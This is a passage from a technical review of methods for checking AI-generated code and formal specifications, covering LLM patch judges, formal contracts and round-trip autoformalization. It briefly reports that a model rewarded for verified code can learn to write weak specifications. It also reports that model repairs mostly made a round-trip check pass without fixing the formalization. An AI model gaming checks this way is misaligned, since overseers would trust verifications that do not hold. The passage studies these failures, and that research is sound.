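| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 6% | 67% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 6% | 45% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 6% | 65% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 9% | 49% | 71.2% |
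| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 6% | 78% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 11% | 51% | 68.8% |

These judges have the opposite bias and wrongly accept far more patches than they wrongly reject. The difference may come from the choice of bugs and the instructions rather than from the newer models. Many of the bugs in Jin and Chen's programs were easy to see, such as a loop for counting digits that stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests. They also told the judges to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

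The labels are uncertain too. The stronger tests were based on Django's official fixes, which can include behaviour that was never requested in the issue. When another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 examined the patches labelled wrong, it found the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. At high effort, the Opus judge accepted one of those 6 patches and 17 of those 32. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore have been correct readings of the text. This would help explain why, across all models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a patch labelled wrong mentioned the defect behind that label.

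Memorization may also have affected the verdicts. Given only the text of an issue, Opus could often reproduce the official fix, presumably because the fix was in its training data. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part. It may have compared the patch with the memorized fix instead of with the issue, but the issues whose fixes it could fully reproduce may also have been harder to judge.

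Even a judge with these error rates improves the code that gets through, but not by much. If one patch in six is wrong, 83.3% are correct without any review, and 90.9% of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort would be correct. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose coding tool uses this kind of review, but they conclude that none of the settings was a strong safeguard.

### Fixed criteria for changes across many files

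Larger changes are also a problem because one verdict has to cover many requirements. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) split 43 development tasks from company software into 750 requirements. The original changes had a median length of 1,465 lines across 15 files. For each requirement, a judge decided whether a coding agent's work covered it fully, partly or not at all.

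Their procedure resembles the obligations prompt, but experts in the business check the list of requirements before any judging starts. Software then finds the relevant code for each requirement, including the connections that make it run. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assesses individual conditions and cites the code, and fixed rules combine its answers into a verdict. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of this procedure with the consensus of three technical reviewers:

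| Method | Agreement with the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 77.6% |
| Plain judge with detailed criteria | 76.0% |
| Agent that searches the project, with detailed criteria | 78.0% |
| Full procedure | 95.2% |
| Full procedure without detailed criteria | 70.3% |
| Full procedure without selected evidence | 87.7% |
| Full procedure without fixed scoring rules | 76.3% |

Giving the plain judge detailed criteria did not help, yet removing them from the full procedure lowered performance by 25 points. The criteria apparently help only if the judge has to assess them one at a time and cannot replace the result with an overall impression. The judge also gave low scores to superficial matches. Patches that contained the expected names but no working code scored 4 out of 100, while the accepted original changes scored 98.

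The 95.2% figure is encouraging, but it applies to patches by one model and depends on criteria that experts have checked. It also does not show whether the errors were mostly false acceptances or false rejections.

In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) had a model write the criteria for checking a car's Wi-Fi software. One agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 extracted rules from the written requirements, and another checked the code against them. If a requirement was vague or contradictory, the first agent reported the problem instead of inventing a precise rule. For example, it found that the sample password in a password policy broke the policy, an error people had overlooked for more than a year.

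The second agent reported eight violations or unclear cases. Zhou and colleagues found no false alarms among those they inspected, and the developers fixed one important bug. But nobody measured how many violations the agent missed, and Jin and Chen's first study could not detect false acceptances either.

### Using a judge's objections to improve the code

A judge's objections can be useful even if its verdicts are too unreliable to decide what gets accepted. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model read the task and inspected a coding agent's work, and it could also run its own checks. It then sent its findings to the agent, which revised the code. Across seven coding models, this raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on a subset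 of SWE-bench Verified. Total cost rose by at most 25%.

Having the coding agent recheck its own work usually brought smaller gains than using a separate model, and the versions that came closest cost about 50% to 75% more than no check. In one task, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python and accepted its translation based on its own tests. The separate model tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL version wrote none. The agent confirmed the difference by reproducing it before changing the code.

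## Round trips through formal specifications

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, and a judge can overlook an error. A proof covers every input the program has to handle, but a machine can only prove statements in a formal language, so someone has to translate the request into a formal specification of the required behaviour. If this translation is wrong, the proof can hold even though the program does not do what the person asked for. Several groups have used round trips to look for such errors.

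### What a verifier proves

Programmers call the formal specification of a single function a contract. Its preconditions define which inputs the function has to handle, and its postconditions define what must be true of the output. For "return the second largest distinct value", the precondition would require a list with at least two distinct values. The function could then do anything with an empty list without breaking the contract.

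A verifier is a tool that tries to prove that code meets its contract. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which looks for an input that satisfies the preconditions but leads to an output that violates the postconditions. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program meets its contract for every permitted input. No tool can decide such questions for all programs, so a verifier can fail to prove that a correct program meets its contract. Programmers often have to help it, for instance by stating a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

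Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a request to sort a list. Suppose the contract requires only that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny, that contract and a program that meets it could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires that no item in the output be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof holds even though the program doesn't sort anything, because an empty list has no items that could be out of order.

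The contract also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line, the verifier rejects the program. If the author had compared sets instead of multisets, a program that drops repeated numbers would still pass.

### Four ways to get a contract wrong

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a formal specification faithful if it accepts exactly the valid inputs and, for each of them, exactly the correct outputs. Preconditions and postconditions can each be too strict or too loose, which gives four kinds of error. The paper illustrates them with a request to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from 0, and to return −1 if k is not there:

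| Error in the contract | A case it gets wrong | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition demands a strictly increasing list | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is sorted, but the contract excludes it | Programs that fail on repeated numbers can pass |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | [3, 2, 3] is not sorted, but the contract allows it | Correct programs that rely on sorted input fail |
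| The postcondition does not allow −1 | For k = 24, the correct answer for the first list is −1 | Every correct program fails |
| The postcondition accepts any position that holds k | For k = 20, it accepts position 3 instead of 1 | Programs that return a later position can pass |

The two errors that make correct programs fail are easier to notice, because someone will investigate why the proof failed. With the other two, the proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look further. One way to find these errors is to search for a trivial program that meets the contract, such as one that returns an empty list. According to Amster and colleagues, the AlphaVerus system does this because a model rewarded for verified code can learn to write weak specifications.

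### How often formal specifications miss the request

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well models write contracts from ordinary language. They had models write contracts for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, using Verus, a verifier for Rust. They then compiled each contract into a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs, and ran it on tests for all four kinds of error. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The researchers counted a contract as correct only if its compiled program gave the right result on every test.

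Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts did not compile. Each model had a budget of $2.50 per problem. Newer models may do better.

Loose contracts were common. In nearly a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's contract accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs in the tests but also accepted at least one invalid input or incorrect output. The model would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs.

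The contracts seem to have been harder to write than the programs. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong contract. One likely reason is that a program can assume its input is valid, while a contract has to state the rules for valid input.

A model asked to check the contracts would have missed many of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own wrong contracts, it approved 49 (26%).

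Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found similar problems in the specifications of successfully verified programs. They tested models on "vericoding", their term for writing code, together with a proof, from a formal specification. The models worked in Dafny, Verus and Lean (a language for mathematical proofs), and the researchers inspected five random successes for each combination of language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task, so roughly a quarter of the inspected programs met a specification that differed from the intended one.

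That figure comes from at most about 125 programs. Models had translated many of the specifications from one formal language to another, so the figure does not measure only translation from ordinary language. Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among the successes than in the whole collection. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) avoids counting such successes by requiring a model, on each of its 400 problems, to write both a specification that covers the requirements and code that the verifier accepts.

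### What a reference specification costs

If a trusted formal specification already exists, researchers can compare a model's version with it. The CLEVER benchmark, as Amster and colleagues describe it, keeps a reference hidden and asks the model to prove that its own specification is equivalent to that reference. *VERINA* (2025), a collection of 189 Lean problems, uses its references to determine whether a model's specification accepts too much or too little. It relies on proofs where they succeed and on tests otherwise.

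Such references take a lot of expert work. VERINA contains 49 problems translated by hand and others that a model translated and people corrected, and at least two people reviewed every problem. *VeriContest* (2026) requires, for each reference, a proof that a program known to be correct satisfies it, tests with wrong outputs, and review by at least two experts.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that 16 of 188 human-reviewed VERINA references, or 8.5%, did not match the intended meaning. That is close to the share of weak specifications in the vericoding sample.

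Reference specifications are useful for comparing models on a benchmark, but they cannot help someone with a new request. If a correct formal specification of that request already existed, the person would not need the model to write one.

### Six checks among three texts

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an early system that needs no reference, checks whether a docstring, a contract and a program agree. In five of its six checks, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. In the sixth, from program to contract, Dafny checks that the program meets the contract. A set of three passes only if all six checks succeed.

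The test used 60 textbook programs in Dafny and four incorrect variants of each. The variants changed the docstring, the contract, both, or the contract and the code. In all 240 variants the code still met its contract, so a verifier alone would have accepted every one.

| Check | How Clover compares the results | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect variants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets contract | Proof | 0% | 0% |
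| Contract to code | Outputs on five inputs | 12% | 38% |
| Docstring to contract | Proof of equivalence | 15% | 92% |
| Contract to docstring | GPT-4 | 0% | 55% |
| Docstring to code | Outputs on five inputs | 18% | 58% |
| Code to docstring | GPT-4 | 3% | 63% |

Together, the checks accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) and rejected all 240 incorrect variants. When Sun and colleagues allowed ten attempts at each check and counted one success as a pass, Clover accepted 52 correct programs (87%) and still rejected every incorrect variant.

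In the check that rejected the most variants, GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the old one. Some of these rejections may have been unrelated to the planted error, since GPT-4 often wrote invalid Dafny and the same check rejected 15% of the correct programs. The comparisons between two docstrings were more lenient, and Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information as long as the texts did not contradict each other. Allowing ten tries lowered the share of incorrect variants that the contract-to-docstring check rejected from 55% to 33%.

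Clover also found errors that nobody had planted. Sun and colleagues ran it on 33 programs from a collection that other researchers had translated into Dafny by hand. It rejected nine, and six of those programs did contain errors. In five the docstring contradicted the precondition, and in one the postcondition was too weak.

All of these programs are short, and each docstring had to determine exactly one output for every input. Seventeen other programs from the same collection did not qualify, mostly because they needed helper functions.

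### Translating the request twice

A solver can compare formal statements exactly, while a model has to estimate whether two English texts agree. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, therefore arrange the round trip so that it ends in a formal statement:

x → y → x′ → y′

Here x is the original text, y its formalization, x′ a description of y, and y′ a new formalization based on x′ alone. The solver looks for a case where one of y and y′ is true and the other is false. If there is none, y and y′ are equivalent. IdentityChain compares programs at the same two points, but it uses tests instead of a solver.

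Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. They do not claim that the results carry over to code. Without repairs, y and y′ were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. For some rules, every attempt at repair failed. These rules often contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another quantity, the same kinds of detail that models drop when they describe programs.

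The solver never compares anything with x, which leaves a serious gap. Suppose x is the request to sort a list, and y requires only that the output be in increasing order. A faithful description of y states only that requirement, and a faithful formalization of the description is equivalent to y. The solver therefore confirms the match, even though the first step dropped the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission like this would pass.

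A match may still be a useful sign of faithfulness if the rules that are hard to formalize are also hard to translate back. The evidence for this is thin. One of the researchers read 25 formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts and found a flaw in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. All four flaws were minor. If the verdicts were unrelated to faithfulness, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about one time in five. The other 8 formalizations that failed were fully faithful, so a failed round trip is weak evidence of a flaw in the formalization.

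When y and y′ differed, a model looked for the earliest step that had gone wrong, and another call repaired it. This diagnosis could answer Somers's objection that a bad round trip doesn't show which translation failed. With up to three repairs per rule, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of traffic rules for which y and y′ were equivalent from 45% to 85%. But only a repair to the first step can change y, the formalization that somebody would use. Claude's diagnoses located the error in that step only 25% of the time for the traffic rules, so most of the repairs made the check pass without changing y.

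The diagnosis was also sensitive to the prompt's instructions. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, after being told to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed this instruction and repeated the first diagnoses, the share fell from 84% to 9% for traffic rules and from 96% to 16% for wildlife rules.

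### Describing a contract without seeing the request

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, tests whether the formal statement matches the original request, which the solver does not check. One model receives only the formal statement and describes it in plain English. A separate model then compares that description with the request and decides whether they state the same requirements. The behaviour-comparison prompt that Jin and Chen tested uses the same idea, but gives a single model everything at once.

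One of their examples is a Dafny method called `remove_front`. The request is to remove the first element of an array `a` and return the resulting array `c`. The contract is:

```dafny
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, a range like this leaves out its upper end, so the postcondition keeps everything except the last element, whereas `a[1..]` would have removed the first. Someone who had just read the request could easily think the contract was correct, because it has the expected form. The describing model, which had not seen the request, wrote that `c` contains all the elements except the last one. This description clearly contradicted the English request, and the judge rejected the contract.

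To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts based on Clover's programs. The others are mathematical problems in three languages for formal proofs: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. The Dafny pairs based on a program that swaps two integers show how the benchmark works. X and Y are the original values of the variables x and y:

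| Version | Request | Contract | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | x becomes Y, and y becomes X | yes |
| Changed request | Assign the second integer to the first | Same as the original | no |
| Narrowed contract | Swap two integers | Applies only if X is 0 | no |
| Changed contract and code | Swap two integers | x stays X, and y stays Y | no |
| Control | Swap two integers | The original's two conditions joined into one | yes |

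The controls are statements that look different from the original but mean the same. Some add a condition that is always true or put two negations in front of a statement. Without the controls, every faithful formal statement in the benchmark would be an unedited original, and a judge could do well by recognizing edited statements without understanding them. Controls make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, so a judge that rejects everything that looks edited gets more than half of the faithful pairs wrong.

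Each control needs evidence that its meaning is unchanged. For Dafny and Lean, software proved the equivalence separately for every statement. For Isabelle and Rocq, Amster and colleagues used only rewriting rules that are valid for any statement.

### What the blind description adds

The main measure is macro recall, another name for balanced accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout:

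| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with a list of harmless differences | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The direct judge sees the request and the formal statement and answers yes or no. It scores 79.6 to 84.0, while claimcheck scores 87.9 to 93.1. Part of the gain comes from better instructions, because claimcheck's judge is also told which rewrites leave the meaning unchanged and which errors to look for. Giving the direct judge the same instructions raised its scores by about 3 to 5 points, but claimcheck still scored 4.2 to 6.0 points higher.

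Most of the remaining gain came from accepting more faithful statements. For Lean, claimcheck accepted about 87% of them, compared with about 70% for the direct judge with the list. But it rejected only 88.4% of unfaithful Lean statements, while the direct judge rejected 95.9%, so the direct judge is the better choice for Lean if the main goal is to keep wrong specifications out. For Dafny, claimcheck did slightly better on unfaithful contracts as well, rejecting 94.5% compared with 92.3%.

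Amster and colleagues then changed one part of the tool at a time. When they let the describing model see the request, the judge's rejection rate for unfaithful statements fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while its acceptance rate for faithful ones stayed the same or rose. One would expect this if seeing the request biases the description towards what the statement should mean.

Showing the judge the formal statement next to the description also lowered macro recall, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Removing the description from that version lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0 points. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites out of the list changed the scores by less than a point, so the judge was not simply getting the answers for the controls from the list.

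The strength of the judge mattered even more. Amster and colleagues compared several judges using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal statement. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over direct judging, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning mode off, gained 6.2 to 27.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, gained only 0.6 to 3.9 points and scored within a point of its direct score with the list. They did not run the fully blind version with Gemini, so it might still have helped.

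Gemini, asked one simple question without claimcheck, scored 94.6 on Lean, 94.8 on Isabelle and 91.4 on Rocq, all higher than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the weaker judge. On those languages, a better judge would have improved scores more than an extra description step. Claimcheck with Sonnet scored higher only on Dafny, with 93.1 against Gemini's 91.4.

The benchmark may also be too easy to show differences between the best methods. Every item is a single short contract or theorem. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements assert the opposite of the original, which is much easier to spot than a missing condition.

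### When direct judging wins

An earlier comparison came out the other way. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, tested three ways of checking Lean versions of problems from China's university entrance exam. People had labelled the formalizations by hand, and DeepSeek-V3 played every role:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
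| Scoring of separate parts | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The round trip scored clearly lower on it than the direct judge. Yu and colleagues do not make clear which answer counts as positive, but the figures make most sense if it is "faithful". In that case, the direct judge accepted every faithful formalization, but 27% of the formalizations it accepted were unfaithful. The round trip rejected half of the faithful formalizations, but only 7% of the formalizations it accepted were unfaithful.

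The result may partly reflect the choice of measure. F1 does not count the wrong formalizations that a judge correctly rejects. If 73% of the formalizations in the sample were faithful, a judge that always answered "yes" would have had the same precision and recall as the direct judge, but its macro recall would have been only 50%.

The best method, which did not use a round trip, split each problem into its premises and conclusions, had the model rate how well the formalization matched each one, and rejected any formalization with a major mismatch.

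Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combine this kind of comparison with a round trip. Their tool, Monty, turns sentences about Java methods into formal conditions. A model describes each candidate condition in English, and a judge checks whether the description includes every clause of the original sentence and adds nothing. Monty averages eight scores from this check and discards candidates whose average falls below a threshold.

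One of the sentences specifies that when a method inserts an element into a list at a valid index, the value at that index afterward is the new element. One candidate covered only indexes smaller than the list's size, but inserting at the end, where the index equals the size, is also valid. The judge detected that the description omitted this case, and the candidate's average score fell below the threshold.

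Liu and colleagues also compared this check with simpler ones by measuring how likely each was to score a correct candidate above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. With the open model GPT-oss, direct judging with access to the method's documentation and parameters reached 0.622, and a plain round trip without them reached 0.610. The clause-by-clause comparison reached 0.659 when the judge could see this context and 0.618 when it could not. None of these scores is high, and the description step alone brought no improvement.

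They had found in an early version that models were too sensitive to differences in wording when they compared a description with the original. The same problem could explain why the round trip in *Mathesis* rejected so many faithful statements. claimcheck's list of harmless differences addresses this problem, so whether a round trip helps may depend on the instructions for the comparison.

Monty also runs automatic tests, so its overall results do not come from the round trip alone. On its main set of 416 tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's first answer was right 75.0% of the time, while the answers Monty returned were right 91.6% of the time. The share of all tasks with a correct answer rose only to 75.7%, so Monty mostly made Qwen more reliable by withholding doubtful answers. On a smaller set of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 90.6% to 92.6%, which fits the finding that strong models gain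 little.

Some differences remain because the original sentence is ambiguous. In the list example, two candidates had perfect scores, but only one of them crashed when the new element was null, Java's value for "nothing". Neither the description nor the original sentence mentioned that case. When this happens, Monty finds an input on which the candidates disagree and asks the programmer what should be true for it. In the experiments, software that knew the correct answer stood in for the programmer. With GPT-oss, such a question could lead to a correct choice in nine tasks in the main set, and it did in all nine.

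## Keeping specification and code in agreement as software changes

A proof, a test or a judge's verdict compares a specification with a program at one moment. Most software keeps changing after that, and programmers do not always update the specification. An outdated specification causes more trouble when agents write the code, because an agent may read it before each change and follow it.

*Codified Context* (2026), an account of using agents on a complex program, describes an outdated specification that led an agent to write faulty code. The specification, for a game's combat system, still referred to old data fields after the developers had changed how the game computed a character's statistics. The agent followed it and connected the damage calculation to the old system. The code looked right, and the error surfaced only in testing.

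### Specifications written for agents

In spec-driven development, people describe a feature in a specification, usually a text file stored with the code, and an agent writes the program from it. In the purest form, people maintain only the specification afterward. Popular tools for spec-driven development include GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and OpenSpec.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared the tools' advice with what people do. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments and 266 active public repositories. They also found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them from 2025 or later. That number overstates serious use, since one app generator produced almost a fifth of these repositories.

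Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most tool users read them only in part or had another agent review them. Most tool makers wanted a specification to describe what to build, not how to build it. But when a model judged a sample of files from the 266 repositories, it found implementation detail in an estimated 77.6% of them. Three quarters of those named specifics such as classes, file paths or library versions. Reorganizing the code can make such details wrong without changing the program's behaviour, so Agarwal and colleagues expect these specifications to become outdated sooner, though they did not measure this.

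Code can be loosely connected to its specifications even under strict rules, as happened in one university course. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build an application with agents. The students had to commit each specification before its code and label every commit with the specification it implemented. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications. About one in seven specifications arrived in the same commit as the code, and one team rewrote its project's history to backdate its specifications. Only 39% of the added lines could be traced to a specification, although some of the rest may have had a specification that nobody cited.

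### How text and code come apart

Most of the people whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had seen specifications and code diverge. Suppose that a specification requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes, but the program waits 60. There are two ways to get there:

- The agent departed from the text while implementing it. Agarwal and colleagues call this implementation drift. The code is wrong.
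- Somebody later decided on 60 minutes and changed only the code. This is spec decay. The text is wrong.

Comparing a specification with its code reveals the same mismatch whether the specification is outdated or the code is wrong, so the comparison can't show which one to correct. That decision requires someone who knows what was intended.

Reddit users who saw agents depart from the specification tended to blame the model or their own instructions and added more explicit rules. Interviewees who saw specifications go stale limited what they wrote down or linked the documents to one another. Most of the checks they described happen when a change is finished. Some people built their own checks to catch specifications that went out of date later, but these were costly and sometimes unreliable. One participant's verification command worked about half the time.

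Mismatches that develop later are also harder to find because a change can affect specifications that nobody is looking at. One participant said that a small change could be related to ten other features. The changed feature may pass all its tests while the program violates another feature's specification.

### One misunderstanding in three places

When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can spread to all three. For instance, if the agent misreads how a request for the second largest number should treat repeated values, all three will agree and be wrong. This is worse than the errors shared by tests and code described earlier, because the specification, which could have served as an independent reference, contains the same error.

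The person who made the request could catch a mistake by reading the specification, but a developer who lets another agent review the text gives up that chance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people should at least write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished program must meet. Most participants who set or checked these criteria, or who reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association among a few volunteers and does not show that they had fewer bugs.

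### How often the text goes stale

No one appears to have published a rate at which the behaviour of real programs drifts from their specifications. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of the specification files in their data had only one recorded commit. This is not necessarily a sign of neglect, because some tools write a new file for every change, with no expectation that it will be revised, and a file that moves to a new folder loses its earlier history in the data. Measuring drift would require checking whether the behaviour changed while the text stayed the same, which they leave to future work.

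The closest measurements concern context files, which contain project instructions and facts that an agent loads at the start of each session. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked these files in 3,346 open-source projects, covering 41,090 references to files and folders and 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others.

| Measurement | Result |
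|---|---|
| References to files and folders that are really wrong | about 2.2% |
| The same in README files, which people write for other people | 3.5% |
| References that somebody corrected after the code had moved | 61% |
| Import rules that the code already broke on the day somebody wrote them | 33 of 184 (18%) |

The low error rate for files and folders is encouraging, but a wrong path is about the easiest mistake to notice and correct. The import rules, which are closer to requirements, did much worse, and nearly all of the 33 broken rules stayed broken. Text and code never agreed in these cases, so this is not really drift. The rules often describe the structure a team wants, and they will mislead an agent that reads them as facts.

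According to Ghimire and Damian, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) found stale references to parts of the code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. This is a share of repositories, so it can be much higher than the share of references that are stale. The projects in Ghimire and Damian's study had about 12 path references each. If each reference had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 23% of the projects (1 − 0.978¹²) would have at least one error. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, though the close match is partly luck because they counted different kinds of reference.

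Ghimire and Damian also compared 7,480 commits to see whether agents break import rules more often than people working without them. Of the commits with signs of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of the other commits. Only 14 commits broke a rule in total, which is too few to establish a difference.

### Fourteen checks before a change to 189 files

A specification can also be wrong about the existing code before any new code is written. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports how much correction one such specification needed. He maintains a coding assistant for VS Code, with 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. Closing the assistant's panel used to end the running request. He wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the complete output and resume live updates when reopened. Much of the code relied on the panel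 staying open, and no existing test covered the new behaviour.

He used his own company's agent with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, and the work went as follows:

1. The agent wrote a specification with changes to 110 files.
2. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the existing source code and corrected the text. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of files rose to 160. The last session found nothing, so Abenhaïm froze the specification.
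3. The agent wrote the code and then fixed the errors that the compiler and the unit tests reported.
4. In 17 more sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row had found nothing.

Nobody reviewed the code, and nobody started the program until step 4 was over. The program then worked as specified. The project's older unit tests showed no regression, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

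The individual counts are a warning against stopping early. After the second comparison with the source, the specification covered 122 files, and this number did not change for three more sessions. Then it rose by another 38. In step 4, the fifth session found only two problems, but the eighth found 13. The fifteenth found ten, immediately before the two that found none. One quiet session is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left. The finished change touched 189 files, so even a specification that had gone through 14 checks did not list every file that the work would involve. (The total of 85 is approximate because Abenhaïm lost the records of five sessions and counted five corrections for each.)

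In this case, an agent made a difficult change to a large program without human code review, and the result was good enough for daily use. This shows that such a change is possible, but we can't derive a success rate from one case. Without a comparison, we also don't know whether fewer checks, or no specification at all, would have worked equally well.

The lack of a test oracle limits the conclusion further. By the calculation used for the gg-bench games, 30 independent sessions without a bug would be compatible with a bug rate of almost one in ten sessions. Errors that depend on exact timing, such as closing the panel just as new text arrives, may be much rarer. The same model also wrote the specification and checked the code against it, while Abenhaïm only skimmed the text. If the model had misread his request, the mistake could have persisted through all 31 sessions, and only somebody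 using the program would have noticed.

Abenhaïm acknowledges most of these limits, including his commercial interest in the tool. He published more than 1,500 pages of logs, and anyone can download the program and try the new behaviour, but the source code is closed. The best next step would be for someone else to repeat the procedure on a public project.

### Carrying an edit across and back

When one description of a system changes, somebody has to update the others to match. Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti, in *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, tested how well language models do this, using class models and database schemas. A class model lists the kinds of things a program deals with, such as customers and orders, and how they relate. A schema describes the database tables that store them.

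The researchers took ten matching pairs of schema and class model and made the same edits by hand in both members of each pair, which gave them correct versions for comparison. A language model then received only the edited schema, plus one worked example of a matching pair, and had to write the class model. It then had to write the schema again from its own class model. Ten pairs, ten kinds of edit, four language models and two steps produced 800 outputs.

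The researchers compared each output with the correct version line by line. Their stricter score subtracts errors from the number of correct lines:

score = (correct − incorrect − missing − harmful additions − 2 if the edit is absent) / lines in the output

At the end of the round trip, an output that had lost the edit simply scored zero. In the table, the last column is the average of the published scores over the ten kinds of edit:

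| Model | Edit correct in the class model | Edit correct in the final schema | Final schema loads without errors | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 88% | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 68% | 65% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 55% | 46% | 70% | 22% |

As in IdentityChain, most of the loss happened early. GPT-5 lost 26 of 100 edits when it wrote the class model and a net six more when it converted the class model back. The early losses occurred partly because a schema doesn't state everything a class model contains, such as which class is a special case of another.

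GPT-5's low final score shows that a model can keep an edit while getting much around it wrong. DeepSeek often kept the edit, but almost half of its final schemas did not load.

Dao and colleagues conclude that models handle small, local edits reliably and struggle with edits that reorganize the structure. Their own counts only partly support this. Adding up the four models gives 40 round trips for each kind of edit:

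| Edit | Correct in the final schema |
|---|---|
| Delete an attribute | 37 of 40 |
| Rename a class | 35 |
| Split a class in two | 33 |
| Move an attribute | 27 |
| Turn a contained part into a reference | 27 |
| Merge two classes | 26 |
| Add a common parent class | 25 |
| Rename an attribute | 20 |
| Replace free text with a fixed list of values | 19 |
| Change how many items a relationship allows | 17 |

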